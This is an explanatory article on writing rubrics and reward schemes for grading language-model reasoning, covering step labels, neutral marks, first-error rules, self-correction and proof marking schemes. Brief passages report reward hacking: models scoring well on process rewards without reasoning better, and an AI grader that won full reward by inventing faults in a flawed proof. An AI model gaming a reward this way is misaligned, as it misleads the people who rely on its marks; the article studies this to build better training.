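# Designing rubrics for grading AI reasoning, and weighting penalties for bad logic against wrong answers

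## What graders of AI reasoning are asked to judge

A language model that works on a mathematics problem usually writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Developers collect marks on traces, final answers or both, and use them to train the model further. People who mark reasoning are called graders, and models that do so are called AI graders. Both may work from a rubric, a list of criteria that a response can meet or fail. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide what counts as a fault in reasoning and how heavily to penalize it compared with a wrong answer.

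A trace consists of steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind treated each line of a solution as one step and the line with the final answer as the last. Models do not always put each step on its own line. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI first had to train their model to do this so that graders had clearly separated steps to mark.

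### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a problem, each response receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more likely. A grader's written comment on a false step affects this update only if it changes the reward.

A response's advantage is how far its reward lies above or below the rewards of other responses to the same problem. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the spread. If a model answers a problem four times, and two right answers earn 1 while two wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.5. Before scaling, the right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, so training strengthens the former and weakens the latter. If all four answers are right,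 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if one response reached the answer through nonsensical reasoning.

The rewards in this example are outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct. Process rewards depend on the quality of the reasoning, either for each step or for the whole trace. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to use both in GRPO, describes the tradeoff. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to exploit if the answer checker is sound, but they give a single number for a whole trace and don't show which steps helped. Process rewards can identify the faulty step, but they usually come from a trained model that may be biased or badly calibrated, and the model learning from these rewards may find ways to score well without reasoning any better.

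Grading reasoning steps also takes more human labor than grading final answers. Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with integer answers, so a program could check each answer by comparing two strings. They had no reliable program for checking the steps in between, so they had people check them.

### The four cases

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be valid or invalid. The table gives an example response for each combination, using the problem "simplify 16/64", whose answer is 1/4. The marks in the reasoning column do not cover the line that states the final answer.

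| Final answer | Reasoning | Response | Outcome reward | Mark for reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | Divide top and bottom by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Answer: 1/4. | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Invalid | Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64. Answer: 1/4. | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Valid | Divide top and bottom by 16. 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, which gives 1/4. Answer: 4. | 0 | 1 |
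| Wrong | Invalid | Subtract 10 from top and bottom, which gives 6/54. Answer: 1/9. | 0 | 0 |

When the answer and reasoning are both good or both bad, any sensible weighting ranks the responses in the same order. The choice of weights matters when one is good and the other is bad.

A right answer with at least one invalid step is a false positive. For example, crossing out the shared digit in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4 instead of 13/32. On 16/64, an outcome reward reinforces the trick as much as dividing by a common factor, because both earn 1. Uesato and colleagues counted reasoning errors only among solutions with right answers, because anyone who knows the answer can already reject the other solutions, while bad reasoning that reaches the right answer passes that check. They also point out that students need correct steps as well as the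 correct result.

In the best earlier system that Uesato and colleagues cite, 14% of the solutions with right answers were false positives, meaning that they contained a reasoning error. Their frequency depends on the problems. Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and thought that it arguably made false positives look more important than they would be elsewhere. A rate measured on short-answer mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other work, such as legal drafting.

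Valid reasoning with a wrong answer is the stranger combination, but it does occur in practice. Strictly, valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so if the last line counts as a step, a wrong answer always means at least one bad step. Lightman and colleagues reasoned this way, arguing that a wrong answer already shows that a mistake exists and step labels add its location. But a model may copy its own result wrongly, as in the table, or misread the question and reason soundly from the misreading. The answer key may also be wrong, or the checker may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. If the rubric doesn't cover these cases, each grader has to decide alone how to treat them.

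The weights affect which responses training strengthens. If a right answer is worth 1 and valid reasoning adds 0.5, a group with one response of each kind receives rewards of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, in the order of the table, with an average of 0.75. The digit trick has an advantage of +0.25, so training still strengthens it, though less than it strengthens the proper method. If valid reasoning instead adds 1.5, the rewards become 2.5, 1, 1.5 and 0, with an average of 1.25. The digit trick's advantage falls to −0.25 and the copying slip's rises to +0.25, so training weakens a response with the right answer and strengthens one with the wrong answer.

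The rubric's author may want that, provided the grader judged the reasoning correctly. If the grader mistook an unusual but sound method for an invalid one, the heavier weight does more harm than the lighter one. On a hard problem where the other three responses in the group fail on both answer and reasoning, the false positive gets the highest reward under either weighting, so training strengthens it.

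### Where people enter the pipeline

People contribute most directly by marking what the model wrote. Uesato and colleagues gave graders the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. They also had people mark 200 solutions with correct answers from each of ten models, solely to measure how often the reasoning was wrong. In other schemes, graders give the whole solution a single score, as mathematicians did with complete proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

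People also write the rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for qualities such as correctness, completeness or safety. In a common form, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. One set of principles may cover every task, or each problem may have its own rubric, and a model can draft the criteria instead of a person. Shan and Shao stress that because criteria are ordinary sentences, their ambiguity and how fine or coarse they are affect the training itself. A vague criterion can do repeated damage because an AI grader may apply it to every response in a training run.

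Some graders are asked to check the work of AI graders. Shao and colleagues first rewarded an AI grader for predicting the score that experts had given a proof. They found that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and listing faults that did not exist. The team's experts therefore began to mark the AI grader's written analyses as well as the proofs.

Human grades seldom train the final model directly, because training needs rewards for far more responses than people can read. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions for each of about 7,100 training problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions in one round, but had human labels for only 1,560 after cleaning. A limited set of grades like this can instead train a reward model, which then scores new outputs, either to provide the reward during training or to pick the best of several finished solutions. Uesato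 and colleagues used a language model that predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step.

Reward models can be trained on final answers as well as on human marks. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on whether each full solution reached the reference answer, and Lightman and colleagues did the same to compare it with a reward model trained on step labels. Their answer-based labels had a known flaw: solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were labeled correct in the training data.

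The indirect route also creates a problem on the graders' side. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes reward models trained on millions of human preference judgments, and warns that such models can absorb quirks of the labelling along with its intended content. If many graders go easy on confident prose, for example, the reward model can learn to favour it, even though no rubric mentions it.

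### From step labels to answer checking and back

Human labelling of individual reasoning steps was prominent in 2022 and 2023. Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback for a language task. They found that process feedback, or a reward model that imitates it, mattered much more for the quality of the reasoning than for the number of right answers. Lightman and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, releasing 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions as the PRM800K dataset. They used the resulting reward model to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solution-writing model by reinforcement learning.

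Both teams focused their labelling on failures. Uesato and colleagues took training samples from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and Lightman and colleagues looked for wrong-answer solutions that their current reward model rated highly. This is an efficient way to teach a reward model about mistakes it misses, but it means that neither team looked for false positives, which an answer check cannot catch, when it collected training labels.

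Researchers turned to automation because step labels were expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from human annotation to labels produced by search procedures or formal proof tools, and to hybrid methods that use human annotators only when the automatic signal is uncertain. According to the survey, human labels are accurate but costly and limited in scale, and researchers often use them to seed automatic methods or as the standard for testing them.

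Some recent work trains reward models without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a reward model read a solution, write out its reasoning, label each step and then predict whether the outcome is correct. Only the prediction earns a reward. The paper argues that training will favour honest step-checking when a good prediction depends on tracking which steps are valid. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when reward models trained on answers alone agreed better with human step labels than with the answer labels, though they cautioned that the effect might be specific to their dataset. The argument is weakest for false positives, where a solution reaches the right answer despite a bad step, because a reward model can correctly predict "right answer" without detecting that step.

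Meanwhile, developers of reasoning models, which write long traces before answering, had turned to checking only final answers, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. By November 2025, Shao and colleagues called it the conventional approach to training on mathematics. They reported that within a year it had taken models from poor results to near-perfect scores on AIME and HMMT, two competitions that mark mainly final answers. But a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and a proof may have no final answer to check. Models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted other invalid proofs as valid.

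Researchers returned to grading reasoning through rubrics and proofs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turned checklists into a training reward and reported a relative improvement of up to 28% over simple rating scales on a set of health questions. These checklists can include criteria for reasoning, but they grade the response as a whole. DeepSeekMath-V2 graded reasoning more directly. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, an AI grader learned from those scores, and the grader's marks became the reward for a model that wrote proofs. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

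Checking the final answer remains the default wherever a program can do it. Zheng and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that reward models which judge only final answers still largely dominated, and *VeriGate*, from May 2026, treats rewarding only the final answer as typical in training with verifiable rewards. Both are descriptions by people in the field, not counts of training runs. Rubric rewards have spread quickly, but mostly to other kinds of work. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, nine are for general text and only two are for reasoning or for mathematics and code.

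*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using rules and test cases to grade tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the developer prepares training data with rubrics and uses the model itself as the grader, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

Demand for human judgment elsewhere is still large. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 of them in 2025. They use detailed rubrics to grade tasks such as financial memos and legal briefs. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, by the journalist Joseph Cox (2026), describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise several replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. According to an internal document cited in his follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's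 AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review others' work. The rating work in Cox's reports concerns chat replies, so it doesn't show how many people still mark reasoning step by step.

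## Writing criteria for a single reasoning step

Instructions for grading single steps must specify what counts as a bad step, which labels graders can use, what graders do after the first error, and whether they see the right answer. DeepMind and OpenAI made different choices on several of these points in 2022 and 2023, and both published their definitions with examples of graded work.

### What makes a step bad

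Uesato and colleagues asked DeepMind's graders to find the first step with a "major mistake". A step counted as one if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if it was no longer possible to reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". Dull or badly explained steps are acceptable under this definition, so a grader should accept a line that repeats the question or a true statement that takes ten minutes to confirm.

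Some of the marked solutions that Uesato and colleagues published reach the right answer through a bad step. In one problem, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet it moves. The model wrote 0.2 litres for every ten feet, which is the figure for one foot, and the grader marked that line as wrong. After further slips, the model still gave the right answer, 16 litres. In another problem, a baker who wants to sell 120 crates of bread sells 65 and falls 55 short. The model wrote 120 − 55 = 65 and then 120 − 65 = 55. Both equations are correct, but the grader marked the first because it treats the shortfall as the sales. Graders therefore have to check each step against the problem and the earlier steps, as well as checking the arithmetic. In a third solution, a grader marked a blank line before the final answer, although Uesato and colleagues considered the solution correct. An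 instruction about formatting would probably have prevented that.

OpenAI set a more demanding standard for PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues built, and published the graders' instructions with the data. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, graders rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. A Great step had to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before, and insightful. A step was easy to verify if a grader could check it in about 30 seconds, using a calculator or a quick web search for a theorem if necessary. If a grader needed pencil and paper, the step was Bad because its explanation was inadequate. A step was also Bad if any part of it was false, it was irrelevant to the problem, or it led to an obvious dead end.

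A failed attempt could still be rated Great if a smart person might try it and its failure wasn't immediately obvious. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. A step could also be rated Great for pointing out an earlier mistake that nobody had noticed.

The table applies the wording of each definition to five kinds of step.

| Step | DeepMind's definition | OpenAI's definition |
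|---|---|---|
| States a false intermediate result | Major mistake | Bad |
| States a true result that takes pencil and paper to check | No mistake | Bad |
| Repeats the question | No mistake | Okay |
| Keeps listing examples after the pattern is plain | No mistake | Okay |
| Tries a sensible method that later fails | Unclear | Great |

The failed attempt is hard to classify under DeepMind's definition. A solver who proposes a method asserts nothing false but has to abandon the method to reach the solution, and a strict grader could call that undoing the step. This should seldom matter on short grade-school problems, but a rubric for competition problems, where people routinely try methods that fail, has to define whether such steps count as errors.

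OpenAI's verification rule encourages models to explain themselves, but it marks both false steps and overly compressed ones as Bad, so graders can't later penalize the two faults differently from that label alone. Whether a step passes the 30-second limit also depends on who is checking it. A rubric that penalizes false steps more heavily than unexplained ones needs a separate criterion for each.

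For *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 marked solutions for testing error detection, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave graders a list of typical errors and left the rest to their judgment. The list covered mathematical errors such as miscalculations, logical errors such as unwarranted assumptions, conceptual errors such as misapplied ideas, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. Graders did not have to name the type of error they found, because the team considered classifying errors intractable. All the graders had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, and such an open list would work badly for less expert graders.

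### What a neutral label is for

DeepMind needed only two labels because they marked only whether a step came before the first major mistake. OpenAI used three labels, Great, Okay and Bad, which its data files record as +1, 0 and −1 and which Lightman and colleagues call positive, neutral and negative.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* describes the neutral label for a reasoning step in two ways that don't quite match. In the body of the paper, the label signals ambiguity, and a neutral step may be subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress. The graders' instructions agree with the appendix and describe a neutral step, which they call Okay, as one that sounds like something a person would say but adds nothing of substance. Anyone who copies the scheme should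 choose one meaning, since a subtly misleading step that is neutral under the first definition would be hard to label neutral under the second.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how a model can go from making progress to stalling. To find the last digit of 2^10000, a model might work out 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, one power per step. The grader should rate the early steps Great because they reveal a pattern, then switch to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10, because by then the model should have noticed that the last digits repeat. OpenAI left the exact point to the grader.

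The sample record in OpenAI's repository is for a problem that asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The grader gave 0 to the first line, which restated the goal, and 0 to the second, which proposed factoring both numbers. Another grader might have rated that proposal Great because it sets a direction. The third line claimed that 200,000 equals 2^9 × 5^4, which is actually 320,000. The grader gave it −1, and marking of the solution ended there. The grader spent about four and a half minutes on the record, including the time spent rating four alternatives to the incorrect line.

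Lightman and colleagues kept the neutral label so that they could decide later whether to count it as positive or negative. The choice hardly affected how well their reward model selected among finished solutions. When the model picked one of 1,860 candidates per problem by multiplying step scores, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. Scoring each solution by its weakest step instead gave 77.6% and 77.8%.

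Whether a step made progress mattered more when graders built solutions one step at a time. In the first phase of PRM800K, each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Many of these solutions got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made very slow progress. A model rewarded for every neutral step could get stuck in the same way.

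Other datasets define "neutral" differently. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), which used AI graders to label reasoning about images, defines a neutral step as one that is relevant but has minor flaws or gaps. Merging those labels with PRM800K's would mix slightly flawed steps with correct steps that don't advance the solution.

Redundancy can also count as an outright error. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert faults into correct PRM800K solutions. Two of the benchmark's nine test categories cover redundant steps and circular reasoning. They acknowledge that redundant steps don't make a solution incorrect, but object that such steps add computation and make the solution less clear. On their scale, 14 open reward models averaged 50.5 at detecting redundant steps and 61.5 at detecting statements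 that contradict known facts, while people scored 80.2 and 84.8. The models' weakness on redundancy may come partly from training on labels that treated it as harmless.

A neutral mark also has to be distinguishable from no mark. OpenAI told graders to use a separate "Unsure" option sparingly, for steps the instructions didn't cover, and planned to review those steps and update the instructions. According to *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, the tool stores a skipped step as 0 when only two labels are enabled. When three are enabled, it stores a neutral judgment as 0 and leaves skipped steps empty. Pooling files from both settings would therefore make some skipped steps look neutral.

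### After the first error

Both early projects asked graders to stop at the first error. Uesato and colleagues then automatically labelled every later step incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues left later steps unmarked in their second phase.

Lightman and colleagues had two reasons for having graders stop at the first error. The first was to compare step labels fairly with labels based on final answers. When graders stop there, step labels add only the error's location to what a wrong answer already reveals. Marking further errors would have given step labels a greater advantage. The second reason was to limit the graders' work. If no program can check the final answer, a grader has to look for the first mistake anyway to know whether a solution is correct. Neither reason implies that marks on later steps are useless.

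Zheng and colleagues followed the same rule for ProcessBench, for the more general reason that graders could reasonably disagree about the steps after an error. Suppose a model calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. The later steps follow logically from x = 2, but they belong to a solution that has already failed.

One solution is to apply each label to everything up to and including a step, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does. Once an error has occurred, every later label records an error too, because every longer stretch of the solution contains that error. DeepMind's labels work the same way, recording whether "the steps so far are correct". Reading these labels as marks on individual steps is misleading, because "3 + 5 = 8" would count as false whenever it came after a mistake.

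If a rubric labels the first error and every step after it incorrect, and subtracts a point for each, a ten-step solution loses nine points for a slip in the second step and two for the same slip in the ninth. Applying a single penalty for the first error avoids this difference.

Marking every step separately can reveal a second, unrelated mistake or a recovery, but graders then need a rule for errors carried forward. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. A rubric could have graders check these two conditions separately. If an earlier step wrongly gives x = 2, a later line that doubles x and gets 4 is false but follows correctly. Recording both judgments takes longer, but it lets the designer penalize the original slip without also penalizing sound work that depends on it.

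### What graders see

DeepMind's graders saw a reference solution alongside the model's. At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues showed graders the correct final answer but no reference solution. They withheld the solution to avoid steering graders toward one method, and showed the answer because it sometimes helped graders clear up their own misunderstandings.

DeepMind's experience supports the worry that a reference solution can steer graders. Uesato and colleagues at first asked graders to write a corrected version of the bad step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even though the model had begun a different, valid method. Marking a step is a different task from correcting it, but graders may rely on the reference in the same way.

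Graders can probably manage with just the final answer when they could solve the problem themselves, but they seem to need a reference solution for harder problems. The graders for ProcessBench didn't have to solve the problems, yet they told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when unsure of the right approach, which made their marking slower and worse. The team gave them reference solutions and answers, with an explicit instruction to check the model's own steps one by one. When grading code, graders can also test a doubtful step. *CodeTracer* (2026), which traces errors in the work of coding agents, gave graders the reference solution and access to the environment where the agent had run its commands.

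Graders who can see that the answer is right may stop looking for faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) therefore has graders judge the answer's correctness and the location of any error independently. Graders could record any of the four combinations, including a wrong answer with no clearly locatable error. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers in which graders had found no error. These made up less than 1% of cases and came mostly from the Olympiad-level problems. Discarding them keeps a test set clean, but they are worth examining in a training pipeline because some may result from a faulty answer key.

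### The missing case in x² + x = 0

An example in OpenAI's instructions shows how to mark an omission in a solution. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1.

The model first rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, which is a "good" step. Its next step is that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. This is also "good" because the conditional statement is true, though a grader may rate it "okay" because it leaves somewhat unclear what happens when x is 0. The model then answers x = −1. This step is "bad" because the solution never considered the case x = 0.

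The model could still have gone back to the missing case until it gave its final answer, so OpenAI told graders to check at that step whether the solution was complete. The final answer also had to be correct and follow clearly from the reasoning. If the model had dropped the condition and written that x(x + 1) = 0 means x + 1 = 0, the second step would have been false and the grader would have stopped there.

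The instructions apply the same rule to a proof that uses the equation to show that x is an integer. If a model finds x = −1, notes that −1 is an integer and concludes that the proof is complete, that last step gets a bad mark. If it also notes that the remaining case, x = 0, is an integer, every step is good.

Without such a rule, one grader might mark the division as the error and another might mark the answer. For ProcessBench, three graders had to agree on the location of the first error, and the team added up to two more graders when the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three graders agreed. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of these disagreements involved omissions, but omissions are an obvious possible cause because no single line contains them.

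### Traces that backtrack and correct themselves

Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps. Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try a method, express doubt about it, then go back and try another. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 such traces that average about 4,400 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

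Splitting long traces at blank lines produced so many tiny steps that marking became very hard, so He and colleagues had a language model group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask such as analysing the problem or verifying a calculation. The average trace had 16 sections. For each section, graders recorded whether it introduced a new strategy, whether it helped lead to the right answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained a reflection, meaning a passage where the model re-examines its work. If they found an error, they gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. Checking every section for errors cost about $15 per trace on average.

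A rubric that scores usefulness separately from correctness doesn't need a neutral label, because it can mark a section as correct but useless. Graders judged 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless. These shares may overstate the waste in ordinary traces, because the team selected traces that automatic checks had flagged as probably wrong, and the traces came from early reasoning models such as QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. *First Try Matters* (2025) similarly reports that reflections mostly confirm an answer the model already has and seldom correct it. A criterion that gave credit for any visible self-checking would therefore mostly reward repetition.

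The assumption that nothing after the first error can be right also fails when a model corrects itself. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) proposes that a later step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. After such a correct step, marking can return to normal. The table compares three schemes on a short invented trace for "What is 15% of 80?"

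| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of 80 is 8. | Correct | Positive | Correct |
| 5% of 80 is 5. | Incorrect | Negative | Incorrect |
| So 15% is 8 + 5 = 13. | Incorrect | Unmarked | Incorrect |
| Wait, 5% is half of 10%, so it is 4. | Incorrect | Unmarked | Correct |
| 15% is 8 + 4 = 12. Answer: 12. | Incorrect | Unmarked | Correct |

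Yang and colleagues tested three open reward models on two sets of solutions, all with right answers. One set contained no errors, and the other contained errors that the model writing the solutions had corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones, while another accepted 79% and 27%. These drops are failures only if a self-corrected solution should pass. Under a rubric that fails any trace with a false step, the reward model that rejected most of the self-corrected solutions did best.

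The team had an AI grader apply its two rules and trained a reward model on the resulting 1.7 million samples. When that model chose among 64 candidate solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 81.6% of problems from the MATH test set, compared with 77.8% for the next best. On the harder 2024 AIME problems, it only tied with an existing reward model, at 26.7%. For selecting answers, the rules therefore look at least as good as stopping at the first error, but these results don't show how heavily to penalize a corrected mistake.

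*The Answer Is Not the Argument* uses a stricter rule for locating errors. Graders mark the earliest false assertion, even if the model later repairs it or never uses it. False claims made while exploring also count, such as bad algebra that leads the model to reject a method. In the table's example, graders would record an error at the second step and a correct answer. This rule is easier to apply consistently because graders don't have to work out what each mistake caused.

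Grading each step can also flag mistakes that didn't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the statements in a trace depend on one another, found that most erroneous steps never serve as premises for the final answer. A penalty for any false step would therefore fall mostly on exploratory work the model had abandoned. Graders can record where the first false step is, whether the trace later corrects it, and whether the answer depends on it, which leaves open whether to penalize it.

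Automatic labeling handles corrected steps badly. A common method has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and labels the step correct if the continuations reach the right answer. If a continuation reaches that answer by fixing a mistake in the step, it still counts in the step's favor. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reduces the problem by having a language model check whether a continuation succeeded by explicitly revising the step, and counting it as evidence against the step if so. Anyone who mixes such labels with human marks should check that both treat repaired steps the same way.

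Coding agents also backtrack, and *CodeTracer* has a separate category, the trial-and-error step, for a patch that the agent later overwrites with the correct fix. Graders mark an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect and note the ambiguity. When a setup step fails because of an outside cause, such as a network timeout, they mark it incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem.

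A model can also go wrong by giving up a method that would have worked, and this is harder to identify. In *ARBOR* (2026), four language-model researchers judged whether steps flagged by software were real failures, and could answer "undecided". In 11 cases, about an eighth of those concerning abandoned approaches, they couldn't tell from the text whether the approach was still viable. After seeing the software's viability check, they settled nine of the 11 and agreed with the check on seven. A criterion against giving up too early therefore needs an "undecided" option, and graders may need evidence from outside the trace to apply it.

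## Writing a points scheme for a whole solution

Labeling individual steps doesn't produce the single score a grader needs to reward a solution or compare it with another. To get that score, the grader can pick a level on a general scale, add up points for particular achievements, or score the solution against a list of weighted criteria. This choice matters most when a solution omits a justification, asserts a key claim without proof, or uses a valid method that the rubric's author did not foresee.

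### Holistic scales

A holistic scale describes levels of overall quality and uses the same descriptions for every problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives one from 0 to 7. A proof with major logical flaws but some relevant fragments gets 1 or 2. One that makes real progress but has errors or gaps that invalidate it gets 3 or 4. A valid proof with only minor issues gets 5 or 6, and a complete, sound proof gets 7. DeepSeekMath-V2's scale has only three levels.

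These descriptions don't mention a method, so graders can easily apply them to a solution that uses an unexpected one. Gaps are harder to mark. A proof that omits a justification or includes an unproved assertion gets 5 or 6 if the grader thinks the gap is minor, and 3 or 4 if the grader thinks it invalidates the proof. The scale doesn't help the grader decide between the two.

Ma and colleagues measured how much a problem-specific scheme helps AI graders. When OpenAI's o3 model had only the holistic scale, its marks differed from human experts' by an average of 1.68 points. With a problem-specific scheme instead, the average difference was 1.07, and five other models improved too. Part of the gain came from using the same scheme as the experts. When o3 also had a reference solution, adding the experts' scheme cut the average difference from 1.33 to 0.96, while a newly generated scheme cut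 it only to about 1.2.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had AI graders pass or fail proofs, and found that adding a rubric did little to improve the graders' judgment. When they used experts' 0 to 7 marks, they counted 6 or more as a pass. A detailed points scheme may matter mainly for ranking incomplete proofs, since a pass-or-fail test fails them all.

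### Marking schemes from 0 to 7

Ma and colleagues built the ProofBench dataset from 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Each problem has its own scheme, which a language model drafted from the official solution. A scheme has three parts: checkpoints that earn points, items that look relevant but earn no credit, and deductions for typical mistakes.

One problem, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme has four checkpoints:

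- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have all distinct real roots, or 1 point for a partial proof

A proof that doesn't justify the reduction gets at most 6 points, and one with a flawed argument at the last checkpoint gets at most 5. A proof loses 1 point for minor gaps. Merely stating theorems or working through specific examples earns no points.

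A cap and a flat deduction affect weak proofs differently. A proof that has earned 3 points loses nothing to a cap of 5, but a deduction of 1 takes it down to 2. In their instructions for writing schemes, Ma and colleagues limit the total loss by applying only the largest deduction. They also allot at least 4 points to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work, and rule out deductions for slips in notation or arithmetic that don't affect validity.

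When a solution uses a method the author didn't foresee, the grader looks for steps that play the same logical role as the checkpoints and awards the same points. The grader doesn't deduct points for a step that the new method doesn't need. If the author knows of two methods in advance, the scheme can list a separate chain of checkpoints for each, and the grader counts only the chain with the higher total.

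Two experts reviewed the drafted schemes and found that many gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma or formula, which they thought was the most important fault to fix. The schemes also tended to tie points to the steps of the official solution. For one problem, the official scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the solver had proved, while the drafted scheme gave it for steps in the official argument. A solver who proved a weaker bound by another method could earn points only under the official scheme.

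Official competition schemes can also be much less generous to partial work. In one that Ma and colleagues used as an example, a correct solution gets 7 points, while the partial credits are worth 1 or 2 points and don't add together. Additive checkpoints allow scores in the middle of the scale. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used schemes in the ProofBench format to train a small model to write proofs, because partial credit gives denser feedback than success or failure alone. Training can then favor the better of several incomplete proofs, which would otherwise all earn 0.

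Additive schemes can penalize one mistake twice. Ma and colleagues found that their AI grader sometimes withheld several checkpoints for a single error and then applied a deduction for it too. This could reduce a solution with substantial progress to 0. A scheme can prevent this by stating that no deduction applies to an error that has already led to a withheld checkpoint.

### Seven points for steps and three for the answer

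*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives separate credit for reasoning and answers. Each of its 150 problems comes with a "reasoning skeleton", a list of two to ten statements that a solution needs to reach the answer. Three graders with degrees in mathematics or related fields marked each trace out of 10, and the team averaged their marks. The table gives the full rubric.

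| Part of the mark | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0 to 7 | 7 × M/N, where N is the number of skeleton steps and M is the number covered. An incorrect step doesn't count as covered. |
| Final answer | 0 or 3 | 3 if it matches the reference answer |
| Redundancy | Deduct 0 to 1 | For verbose, repetitive or circular reasoning |
| First critical error | Deduct 1 − (k − 1)/N | k is the position of the first error that affects the main line of reasoning. No error, no deduction. |
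| Lack of rigor | Deduct 0 to 1 | For faults such as an unproved construction, missing cases or no argument that a result is optimal |

The total can't fall below 0. With a five-step skeleton, the deduction for the first critical error is 1 point at the first step and falls by 0.2 per step to 0.2 at the last. The incorrect step also earns no coverage, so the solution loses another 1.4 points. The error therefore lowers the total by 1.6 to 2.4 points if the solution covers all the other steps.

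The three deductions total at most 3 points, which is also what the answer is worth. A right answer with no acceptable steps can score from 0 to 3, and a solution that covers every step but gives a wrong answer can score up to 7.

The rubric leaves two details for anyone copying it to settle. It doesn't specify when a redundancy or rigor deduction should be 0.3 rather than 0.8. It also doesn't specify whether k counts steps in the skeleton or in the model's trace. If a trace has its first error at step 8 and the skeleton has five steps, the formula gives a deduction of −0.4, which would be a bonus. Counting by position in the skeleton avoids this.

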